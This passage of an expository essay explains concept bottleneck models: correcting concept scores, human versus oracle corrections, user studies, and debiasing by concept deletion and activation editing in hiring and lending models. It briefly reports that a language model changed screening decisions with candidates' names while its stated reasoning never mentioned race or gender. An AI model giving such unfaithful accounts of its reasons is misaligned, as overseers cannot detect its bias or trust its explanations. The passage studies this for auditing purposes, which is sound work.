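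Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) report crossings of this second kind in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained a sum of small decision trees to imitate the linear final layer of CBMs, using yes-or-no concepts. The second dataset in the table puts the birds on different backgrounds at test time, so a model that relies on the background fails.

| Dataset | Linear layer, uncorrected | Trees, uncorrected | Rounds of correction before the trees lead |
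|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 79.8% | 75.9% | 3 |
| Birds on changed backgrounds | 51.8% | 47.9% | 1 |

On the changed backgrounds, seven rounds of correction with the trees matched 30 with the linear layer. Each round covers up to three concepts, so three rounds can require nine answers from a person. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to the trees' yes-or-no inputs, which take a corrected value directly, while the linear layer needs the percentile rule.

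The crossing point applies only to cases that somebody actually reviews. Suppose one model is d points worse than another without correction and e points better with it, and reviewers correct a share q of all files. The first model is more accurate overall only if

q > d / (d + e)

With d = 4 and e = 6, reviewers would have to correct more than 40 percent of files. A bank that checks only appealed refusals, perhaps 5 percent of applications, would do better with the model that is more accurate uncorrected. (The formula assumes that reviewed files are typical. If reviewers see mostly the model's mistakes, e should be measured on those files, and the required share may be lower.)

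### Choosing what to ask

Koh and colleagues corrected the bird concepts in random order, so many of the corrections were irrelevant to the photograph. Later methods choose which concept to ask about in each case.

In the loan example, only a definite "yes" on savings or a definite "no" on debt could change the refusal. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, asking about savings has a 40 percent chance of reversing the decision, and asking about debt has a 20 percent chance. The officer should ask about savings first, unless the debt is much easier to check.

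Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn the same considerations into a score for each concept that nobody has checked yet:

score = α × uncertainty of the concept + β × its expected effect on the decision − γ × cost of asking

The method selects the concept with the highest score for labeling, updates the prediction with the label and repeats until the budget runs out. The three weights come from a small validation set. For chest x-rays, the researchers consulted specialists and set labeling costs of 1, 3 and 10 for easy, moderately hard and very hard concepts.

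With five questions per case, the method clearly beat asking them in a fixed order on the bird, chest x-ray and knee data. The size of the gain is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports 5 to 10 percent over competing methods and its results section reports 20 to 25 percent over any fixed order. An oracle that also knew the right answer, and so could always pick the most useful question, did noticeably better than the method.

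Shen and colleagues use the trees to choose questions, looking for the combinations of concepts whose contributions differ most between the possible outcomes. They also tested this on news articles and restaurant reviews that the model had misclassified. Their method repaired the errors in fewer rounds than the alternatives, and choosing by the linear layer's weights did worse than choosing at random. In one review, the model predicted five stars instead of four because it had overrated a concept called "Customer Expectations", and one round of correction fixed it. Since the sample contained only misclassified texts, the test couldn't measure how often the same corrections would make a correct prediction wrong.

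### Updating the other scores

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small network that revises the remaining concept scores each time a person corrects one. The network learns from the existing concept labels which concepts tend to occur together, and it never overwrites a value that a person supplied. The revised scores also determine which concept to ask about next, which helps avoid questions whose answers can be inferred from earlier corrections.

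| Target | Corrections without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 93.9% task accuracy | about 24 | about 16 |
| Animals, 98% task accuracy | 19 | 12 |
| Birds, concept loss cut to a tenth | 23 | 11 |
| Animals, concept loss cut to a tenth | more than 60 | about 16 |

The savings in the last two rows are larger than in the first two because many of the repaired concepts did not affect the decision. Realignment helped little on photographs of celebrities. Task accuracy there stayed below 38 percent even after the oracle had corrected every concept, because correction cannot supply information that the concept list leaves out.

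*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* builds the relationships between concepts into the model, which stores a joint probability for all of them. The paper tests the model with two ways of choosing questions and also with questions in random order, to separate the benefit of using answers well from the benefit of asking good questions. The model had the best accuracy over the sequence of corrections on all three datasets, however the questions were chosen.

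In lending, realignment can make a score less accurate in ways that the benchmarks don't show. Suppose an applicant proves that she has cleared her debt. In the bank's records, people without debt tend to have savings, so the network may raise her savings score. But if she emptied her savings to pay the debt, the true value has gone down. The bank would then be deciding partly on a guess drawn from other people's files. It could reasonably use realignment to pick the next question but base the decision only on checked values and scores from her own file.

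The number of questions saved is also likely to be smaller outside the bird data. In that data, all birds of a species share the same labels, so a few answers determine most of the others. Loan applicants don't fall into groups with shared labels in this way.

### When people make the corrections

The shared labels also make oracle corrections look more effective than human corrections would be. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports 99.8 percent accuracy on birds after correcting every concept in a model trained on clean labels. But a full set of these corrections nearly identifies the species, which most people looking at the photograph couldn't do. In the audit described earlier, the models matched the standard labels more often than a crowdworker did. Letting a typical crowdworker overrule the model on a typical concept would therefore lower the scores, at least when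 measured against those labels.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) found much the same problem in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model uses examples of human answers to learn when to hand a concept over to a person, with an adjustable penalty for each handover. In a test on birds, they simulated the human answers from the annotators' recorded uncertainty and found no advantage in handing over concepts.

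A model can also hand the final decision to a person. Pugnana and colleagues tested this on small photographs whose concepts could not distinguish a cat from a deer. With no penalty for handovers, a model that could hand over only concepts reached 90.7 percent accuracy, even though the researchers assumed that people always got the concepts right. When the model could also hand over the decision, which it did for 18 percent of photographs, accuracy rose to 98.4 percent. A lender with an incomplete concept list may therefore gain more from letting loan officers decide some cases than from letting them correct the model's concept scores.

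In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to label all 28 groups of bird concepts on two photographs each, expressing any doubt by giving a probability for every plausible answer. About half of the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong. Correcting the models with these answers helped far less than correcting them with the oracle's, and some corrections turned a right classification into a wrong one. Training the models on uncertain labels recovered part of the loss.

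Part of the difficulty is turning doubt into numbers. When an annotator marked an answer as "probably" right, the researchers had to decide what probability that meant, and their choice could change accuracy dramatically. People also consistently gave unlikely answers too little probability and likely ones too much.

Collins and colleagues point out that people may also be unable to judge the concepts a model is uncertain about. In Chauhan and colleagues' examples, the method selects the colour under a shadowed tail and the shape of a folded wing for a person to check, but a person looking at the same photograph can't see those any better. A loan officer is in a better position because she can ask the applicant for a document that was not in the file.

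Errors in training and errors in correction make each other worse. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* found that correcting concepts could not repair a model trained on noisy labels, and that slight mistakes in the corrections then caused pronounced further losses. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that actually rely on their concepts gain more from right corrections and lose more from wrong ones. Reviewer quality therefore matters most for these models.

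### What happened in experiments with users

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a CBM to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin images, on which the model alone was 70 percent accurate. Seven of the 12 edited concepts, making 93 edits in total, nearly half of them to experiment with the sliders rather than to fix an error. The edits tended to make the concepts more accurate but did not tend to improve the model's diagnosis, which changed after only 14 of them. Participants who edited concepts were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for the others.

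A likely reason is that the doctors corrected the concepts they considered important, while the model gave more weight to others. But the study had 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model's advice. In the groups that saw editable concepts with no other explanation, people who edited an error-prone model's concepts chose the recommended move 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.7 percent for those who didn't edit. With a nearly perfect model, people who edited did worse than those who didn't, at 83.8 percent compared with 86.6 percent. The overall benefit of editing was not statistically significant.

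Bogani and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled test. They randomly assigned people to four kinds of support and asked them to classify either ten emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or ten photographs as one of two sparrow species. The model used six concepts for each task, and the researchers chose the items so that the model was right on 80 percent of them.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
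|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Editable concepts raised people's accuracy by 2 points on emails and 4 on sparrows compared with showing only the model's answer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Fixed concepts produced most of that small gain. They did help people resist bad advice on emails, where people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the answer.

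Participants were more likely to change incorrect concepts than correct ones, but they left most of the incorrect ones unchanged. For emails, they changed 22 percent of the incorrect concepts and 9 percent of the correct ones. For sparrows, they changed 33 percent and 5 percent. An oracle changes all of the incorrect concepts and none of the correct ones. Just over a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did.

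Among those who did edit, accuracy on sparrows was 86 percent, significantly above the 79 percent for the answer alone. Greater motivation may explain the difference, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it, because leaving out the non-editors made no difference on emails. They think editing helps when the task feels hard and the concepts are easy to see. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", are matters of judgement, and decisions on emails were no more accurate after an edit than without one.

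The comparison also favors the CBM, because participants in the "answer only" group saw the CBM's own answers. This leaves out the accuracy gap. A black box that was a few points more accurate would have given that group better advice and might have cancelled the gain.

The email result probably applies better to CVs and reference letters, where "shows leadership" is as debatable as "time pressure". The sparrow result may apply better to debts and missed payments, which documents can verify. Corrections may work best when they come from the person the concepts describe. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender that let users edit its concepts, which made its recommendations 20 to 47 percent more accurate. Users presumably know what they want to read, much as a loan applicant knows whether she has paid off an earlier loan, although the applicant also has a reason to slant her answer.

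An organisation can repeat Bogani and colleagues' design on its own closed files, with its own staff and with the best available black box supplying the answers for one group. This would directly measure accuracy after staff correct the concepts, whereas an oracle gives only an upper estimate.

### Correcting a black box

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) proposes a way to make corrections to an ordinary network. It needs a validation set with concept labels, but the network itself can have been trained without any. The developer first trains a probe, q, to read the concepts from the network's internal features, z. When a person supplies corrected concepts c′, the method searches for new features z′ that stay close to the old ones and from which the probe reads the corrected values:

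choose z′ to minimise distance(z, z′) + λ · L_C(q(z′), c′)

If the applicant shows that she has no debt, the method searches for the smallest change to the features that makes the probe predict no debt. The rest of the network then computes a new decision from the changed features, z′.

This would let a bank keep its black box's accuracy on uncorrected cases, so its curve would start at that accuracy and could still rise with corrections. But the correction relies on the probe, and the network may not use the concept in the way the probe detects it. The smallest change that moves the probe's output to the corrected value could leave intact the information about debt that the network uses, or alter features unrelated to debt. The result also depends on λ and on how the developer measures distance. With the loan table, the applicant can see that removing the debt adds exactly 2.40 to her total,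 but here she would get a new decision without a sum to check.

Hybrid models fall between the two designs. Koh and colleagues warn that a side channel may carry its own version of a concept, and correcting the concept does not change that version. Debot and Marra found that penalising reliance on the side channel during training makes corrections substantially more effective.

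## Removing bias through concepts and internal features

Part of a black box's measured accuracy may come from a correlation that is unlawful to use or that won't hold in deployment. Suppose a firm's managers chose among 100 men and 100 women with the same qualifications, and hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women. A model that accepts every man and rejects every woman matches 130 of those 200 decisions, or 65 percent. A model with no information about gender does best by rejecting everyone, which matches 110, or 55 percent. A CBM whose concepts contain no information about gender would therefore appear to lose 10 points of accuracy, all of which the first model gained by copying the managers' preference for men.

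The accuracy gap between concept bottleneck models and black boxes can shrink or reverse under a fairer test. But developers can remove bias from black boxes too, so the useful comparison comes after a serious attempt to debias both.

### Birds on the wrong background

Koh and colleagues tested what happens when a correlation fails after training. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, choosing one kind of place at random for each of the 200 species. They then shuffled the pairings for the test, so a species shown against the sky in training might appear on grass.

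| Model | Error on original photographs | Error on shifted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard black box | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The CBMs, which had been 2.4 to 6.8 points less accurate than the black box, were now 13.1 to 14.5 points more accurate. In training, the background predicted the species, but it was a poor guide to any single concept. Black wings, for example, occurred in different species that appeared in many kinds of places. The protection was only partial, as the CBMs still got about 7 percent of concepts wrong, twice as many as on the original photographs, and misidentified nearly half of the birds.

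Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and warn that they do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. If the list had included "near water", the bottleneck would have passed the background to the final layer. The comparison also used an unmodified black box. A developer who suspected the backgrounds could have masked them before training, and nobody knows how much of the 14-point difference would have remained.

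### Deleting a concept

A loan officer who corrects a score changes one decision. Deleting a concept from the final layer changes all of them. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* tests such edits on photographs with a misleading companion object. In one case, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, and none of the test photographs did. The edit sets the weight from "dog" to "table" to zero, then scales up the remaining positive weights for "table" so that their total stays the same:

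new weight = old weight × (1 + sum of deleted weights / sum of remaining weights)

If "dog" had a weight of 2 and "chair" and "wood" had 1 each, rescaling would raise the last two to 2 each. Without it, "table" would lose half its support, and the model would often predict another class. The table gives average accuracy over ten such cases.

| Edit | Post-hoc CBM | Hybrid with a residual |
|---|---|---|
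| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Delete the concept | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Delete and rescale | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Retrain on photographs like the test ones | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Deleting and rescaling gave the plain CBM almost half the benefit of retraining, without any new data. The hybrid gained less, probably because its residual still contained information about the dog.

In those tests the researchers knew which concept to delete. They also asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to edit nine models without telling them what was wrong. For each model, a participant saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights and chose which to remove, taking 34 seconds on average. Accuracy rose from 62.0 to 71.9 percent, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4. The hybrid gained nearly as much this time, so a residual doesn't always limit the benefit of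 editing.

A concept bottleneck has a real advantage over an ordinary black box because it gives people a list of reasons to read through. Some bad reasons are harder to spot than others, though. A concept that stands in for gender may look like a good reason to hire someone, while anyone can see that a dog is a bad reason to call something a table.

### Removing features from an occupation classifier

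*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) made a similar edit to a network with no named concepts. It used Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every label right from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

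1. Train a classifier on the internal activity of a language model, here a very small one with 70 million parameters.
2. Use sparse autoencoders to split that activity into features, and find the features that most affect the classifier's answers. There were 67.
3. Read the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it has anything to do with the occupation. Marks and colleagues judged that 55 did not, including features that promote female-associated language in women's biographies.
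4. Set those features to zero and, optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

In the table, "agreement with gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender instead of the occupation. A classifier that ignores gender would score 50 percent. The last column is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Occupation accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
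|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The bottleneck here makes predictions from the similarity between a text and a list of concepts. It does far better than the unedited black box, but 5 to 10 points worse than the edited one, and it still depends more on gender than the edited one does. Comparing only the first two rows would make the bottleneck look better than the black box, but that advantage disappears once the black box is edited.

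The task may be too easy to show much about the method. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a re-run in which deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training gave 93.7 percent accuracy, and 89.2 percent for the worst group, without an autoencoder. In another test, removing just ten features at the point where the model first processes each word gave 85.6 percent, close to the 88.5 percent from removing all 55. The criticism applies more to the dataset than to SHIFT, which still has the advantage that the person reading the features doesn't need to know in advance which correlation to look for.

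Much of the later work uses the same biographies, so it can't settle the matter. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the procedure with more specialised autoencoders, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method needs fewer features and much less computing time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT and adds Amazon reviews to the biographies.

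Results on other tasks are less consistent. The earlier system *FIND* (2020) let people disable features of a text classifier after looking at word clouds of what each one detected. Doing so reduced gender bias on biographies but increased it on two datasets of abusive comments, where many features detected abuse and gender together. Shan and Mueller (2026) removed features from Gemma-2-9B, a much larger language model. This reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions without harming the model's ability to recognise names, but the same way of choosing features increased overall bias on questions about education.

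### Editing a model that screens candidates

Activation editing, sometimes called inference-time intervention, changes a network's internal activations by the same rule for every applicant, whereas concept intervention corrects a single applicant's score. The edited values are not meant to describe any applicant. Activation editing needs no concept layer, so it works on black-box models.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used it on language models that decide whom to interview. They ran each model on synthetic texts that differed in the person's race or gender, and averaged its activity for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some scaling, gives a direction u of length 1. The midpoint between the groups along that direction is b. While the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces its activity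 v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the average along the race direction is 3 for White candidates and 1 for Black candidates, so b, the midpoint, is 2. A résumé at 2.8 moves to 2, and so does one at 0.9. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender at every layer and every word. Setting the value to zero instead had badly damaged some models.

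They tested the edit on real information technology résumés, changing only the names and pronouns. When the prompt gave little context, telling the models not to discriminate was enough to keep the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates under 2 percentage points. When the prompt also described the employer, using text from Meta's careers page, one model, Mistral Small, interviewed Black candidates at a rate 11 points higher than White candidates with the same résumés. Every bias they found favoured Black and female candidates. The edit usually cut the differences to under 1 point and always to under 2.5.

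The edit also worked on anonymised résumés in which the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. The models had favoured candidates from historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that preference, even though the race direction it used was derived from other texts.

The costs varied by model. MMLU is the broad exam mentioned earlier, and the acceptance rates come from the test with the employer's description.

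| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Acceptance before | Acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't account for all of the 13.5-point rise in the last row. If a model interviews one group 12 points more often than another of equal size, and the edit brings everyone up to the favoured group's rate, the average rises by only 6 points. The gender differences were generally smaller than the racial ones, so closing both gaps would raise the average by less than 12 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient as well as less biased, so an employer would have to reset its threshold.

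The study also doesn't measure whether the edited models choose better or worse candidates. MMLU tests general knowledge, so a small drop there is only indirect evidence that screening is as accurate as before.

Reading the models' stated reasons would not have exposed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Their edit requires access to the model's internals. They applied it to four open models, but an employer that rents a closed one may be unable to do the same.

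Later evidence on this kind of edit is mostly favourable. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing demographic directions did at least as well as a prompt to ignore demographics in 16 of 18 comparisons. But Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to avoid bias showed more of it in word-association tasks when they failed to represent race internally, probably because nothing then triggered their safeguards. Their remedy is to strengthen the model's representation of race rather than erase it.

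An edit also covers only the groups and outputs that its developer thought of. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models that had received the usual final training chose women 13 percent more often than identical men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. Editing the directions for race and gender may do nothing about the bias against disabled candidates.

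The direction of bias can depend on what the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, each in two recruiter roles, to estimate salaries for matched résumés. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1 to 3 percent higher for the male version. An employer that checked its edit only on interview rates would not know whether the edit had also reduced bias in salary estimates.

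Even with these limits, activation editing weakens the case for accepting a less accurate model to reduce bias. It removed most of the measured bias in the four edited models and lowered MMLU scores by about a point or less in three of them. But it gives a rejected candidate nothing to check, so it does not weaken the case for accepting a less accurate model because its decisions can be verified.

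### When another concept takes over

Removing a protected concept is often not enough, because the model can infer it from other concepts. Suppose that at the firm that hired 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, 20 of the men and 80 of the women had taken a career break. The managers ignored breaks and hired men and women at those same rates whether or not they had taken one. A linear model with the two concepts "woman" and "career break" learns this pattern correctly.

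| Version | Score | Women's average | Men's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts | 0.60 − 0.30 × woman | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| "Woman" set to zero, no retraining | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| "Woman" deleted, then retrained | 0.54 − 0.18 × career break | 0.396 | 0.504 |

Among the 100 people with a break, the managers hired 24 of the women and 12 of the men, or 36 percent. Among those without a break, they hired 6 women and 48 men, or 54 percent. With "woman" removed, the retrained model therefore penalizes breaks, although no manager ever did. If the firm hires everyone who scores above 0.5, it takes 80 of the men and 20 of the women. Training favors this penalty because it raises the model's agreement with past decisions from 55 to 59 percent.

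The difference between men's and women's averages has come back to 0.108, or 36 percent of the original 0.30. The 36 percent is the square of 0.6, the correlation between the two concepts. With more concepts, the share of the difference that returns in a linear model like this one is R², the proportion of the variation in gender that the remaining concepts explain together. Ten concepts that each correlate weakly with gender can therefore restore more of the difference than one that correlates strongly.

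Setting the weight to zero without retraining works here only because the managers ignored career breaks. If the managers had also marked people down for breaks, the edited model would still mark down people who took them, mostly women. Deleting "career break" as well would prevent this, but could discard something relevant to the job. Whether a career break is relevant is partly a question for discrimination law.

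Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, saw the same effect in practice. Their CBM classified the activity in a photograph as one of 200, such as frying or pedalling. To find stand-ins for gender, they trained a model to predict gender from the same concepts. The strongest predictors included obvious ones, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". They then asked a language model to pick out the most gendered concepts, deleted 46 and retrained the CBM, but it became no fairer. Switching off the same concepts without retraining made it slightly fairer but lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

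Those unlikely proxies suggest leakage. The score for "clay" apparently contains information about the person in the photograph, so removing every concept with a gendered name would still leave information about gender in the remaining scores.

### The gap after debiasing both models

Tong and colleagues also applied adversarial debiasing to a CBM and a black box. In this method, a second network is trained to predict the person's gender from the model's output, and the model is trained to make those predictions fail. To measure bias, they took how well gender can be predicted from the model's predicted activities and subtracted how well it can be predicted from the true activities, with enough random errors added to match the model's performance. A positive result means the model exaggerates the link between gender and activity.

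| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 44.10% | 42.83% | 8.68% | 7.21% |
| CBM with sparse weights | 41.51% | 40.06% | 8.19% | 6.87% |
| CBM keeping only the strongest concept scores | 43.35% | 42.69% | 7.84% | 6.29% |

Debiasing barely changed the sparse CBM's accuracy gap, from 2.6 to 2.8 points. The other CBM's gap fell from 0.75 to 0.14 points, and it ended up with the lowest bias of all the models. After the same debiasing was applied to the CBM and the black box, the CBM kept a modest fairness advantage of about 0.9 points. An unedited CBM was only slightly less biased than an unedited black box, and more biased than a debiased black box.

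The CBM in the last row also needs many concepts to do this well. When Tong and colleagues kept only the 30 strongest scores for each photograph, few enough for a person to read, accuracy fell to 37.5 percent.

### Concept labels that carry the bias

A model can also learn bias from the concept labels. Suppose the people who label a firm's training files recognise leadership in 80 percent of the men who have shown it and in 60 percent of the women. A CBM that reproduces those labels perfectly has a concept accuracy of 100 percent but misses 40 percent of the women who have led, even if its final layer uses the leadership score fairly.

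Wording alone can produce such a difference. Keita and colleagues varied the descriptions in a résumé separately from the name, using terms such as "technical lead" in the male-coded version and "people manager" in the female-coded one. The male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role that they tested. A language model that scores "leadership" from a CV could easily give male-coded wording a higher score too, even with the candidate's name deleted.

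The choice of concepts can also introduce bias. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, gives the example of medical concepts defined from images of the majority population, which may be less meaningful for patients who look different. In hiring, "continuous employment" could describe men's careers better than women's even if it were measured perfectly.

### Checks to run after an edit

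The basic test is to submit each file twice, changing only the demographic clues, and count how often the decision differs. The test should use the prompt the organisation will use in practice, because Karvonen and Marks found little bias until they added an employer's description. It should also cover every output that affects people, including salaries and rankings. If 8 pairs in 100 get different decisions, reducing the standard error of the net difference to half a percentage point takes about 3,200 pairs.

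Some models will pass a bias test before any edit. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, so it makes sense to test a model first and edit it only if the test finds bias.

Matched pairs can miss bias. *PopResume* (2026) points out that inserting a demographic clue into an existing résumé breaks the clue's usual links with the rest of the résumé. In the career-break example, changing "Mr" to "Ms" and leaving the break alone would reveal no bias in the retrained model. The organisation therefore also needs to compare outcomes for real men and women with similar qualifications, and to test whether the remaining concept scores predict gender. If they do, retraining can bring the bias back.

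An auditor with access to the model's internals can add the demographic information back and see whether decisions change. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test for credit decisions that adds the difference between two groups' internal activity to the model's own, shifting it each way, and counts how many decisions reverse. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that such tests often find substantial bias where changing the input shows little. After an edit like Karvonen and Marks's, the auditor should estimate the demographic direction from different data, because the edit would cancel anything added along the direction it removed.

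The developer should also compare the edit with simpler methods, since deleting gendered words matched SHIFT on the biographies. Comparing it with an edit of the same size in a random direction shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the network at all. The same report should include overall acceptance rates and results for groups that the edit did not target, such as disabled applicants.

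Finally, the accuracy gap should be measured again, this time against the debiased black box and on outcomes that past prejudice has not shaped. A lender might use repayment, although it observes repayment only for the people it approved. The firm in the example has only its managers' old decisions, and a fair model will always look 10 points worse when judged against those.

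## Weighing an accuracy loss against verifiability

Suppose a bank has compared its two models fairly, debiased both, and still finds an accuracy gap. Of 10,000 loan decisions a year, the black box gets 1,500 wrong (15 percent) and the concept bottleneck gets 1,650 wrong (16.5 percent). Accepting the 150 extra errors makes sense only if verifiability prevents or repairs at least as much harm as they cause. For appeals alone to make up the difference, reviewers would need to fix about 72 percent of the wrongful refusals that applicants contest, on assumptions set out below, which is a lot to expect. The bottleneck is easier to justify if the bank can shrink the gap, if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval, or if the law entitles people to the real reasons.

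### What people gain from decisions they can check

The argument for interpretable models rests partly on Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations may misdescribe the model, and partly on errors that a test set doesn't reveal. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1 percent of the entries, as Rudin supposes, about 73 percent of forms contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent for a form with three inputs. A concept bottleneck model takes the same long file as input as a black box does, so it is just as exposed to typing errors, but an applicant can look for their effects in a short list of concept scores.

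People also need to know what a model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes the score already covers it will not adjust for it. A loan officer with a list of the model's four concepts can see that none covers the applicant's new job.

Readable models can also help people find faults in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions much more, because it revealed errors in the records and false assumptions about how they were produced. In such cases, the more interpretable approach ends up more accurate.

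This is a better reason to build a readable model than to deploy one. The bank could use a bottleneck to find the faults, clean its data, and then train a black box on the cleaned data, and the accuracy gap might well return. Post-hoc methods can also reveal some faults. Rudin describes a chest x-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from a certain type of machine, and concedes that a post-hoc explanation of a black box would also have exposed this. A deployed bottleneck is more useful for catching faults that begin later, such as a branch starting to record missing incomes as zero.

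Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither rule requires anyone to accept a loss of accuracy. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril making a similar case for the stronger rule. He thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their head.

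### Why many good models may include a simple one

Rudin also doubts that the loss is usually necessary. The argument starts from the "Rashomon effect", which the statistician Leo Breiman named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many datasets admit many different models that are about equally accurate. If L(f) is the error of model f on the training data and f̂ is the best model of its class, the Rashomon set is

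all models f with L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, show that a large Rashomon set will contain simple models if, for every complex model, some simple model behaves almost identically. Measuring the set directly is difficult, so they suggest running several standard algorithms instead. If the algorithms perform similarly without overfitting, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends the same test and lists suitable algorithms, from logistic regression to neural networks.

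Later work explains why such sets are common in decisions about people. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on luck, such as whether their employer closes. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace the effect in four steps:

1. Randomness in the outcomes makes a model's measured error more variable.
2. Models therefore do worse on new data than on their training data.
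3. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out cases, and switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models come close to the best one, so an even simpler model may do as well.

Noise in the outcomes makes a difference in accuracy harder to detect. Suppose one model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and another in 12 percent, and chance reverses 20 percent of the outcomes. The error rates become 26.0 and 27.2 percent, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. The standard error of each rate, measured on 1,000 cases, also grows from about 0.9 points to 1.4.

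The real loss in accuracy depends on the source of the noise. If borrowers' luck reverses the outcomes, the loss is 1.2 points. If clerks recorded the outcomes wrongly, the worse model still makes 2 points more mistakes about real people, but the faulty records make the gap look smaller. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8 and 38.5 percent of labels in real datasets are wrong.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report that seven kinds of model scored between 69.7 and 73.8 percent on a public credit dataset, with an interpretable additive model scoring highest. But boosted trees relied most on an outside risk estimate, logistic regression on how much of their credit people were using, and the additive model on recent credit enquiries. An applicant might therefore get a different reason, and perhaps a different decision,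 from an equally accurate model. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) warns that this makes it hard to justify automating decisions with any single model. A concept bottleneck model lets the applicant check the grounds for a refusal, but those grounds may still depend on which good model the bank happened to choose.

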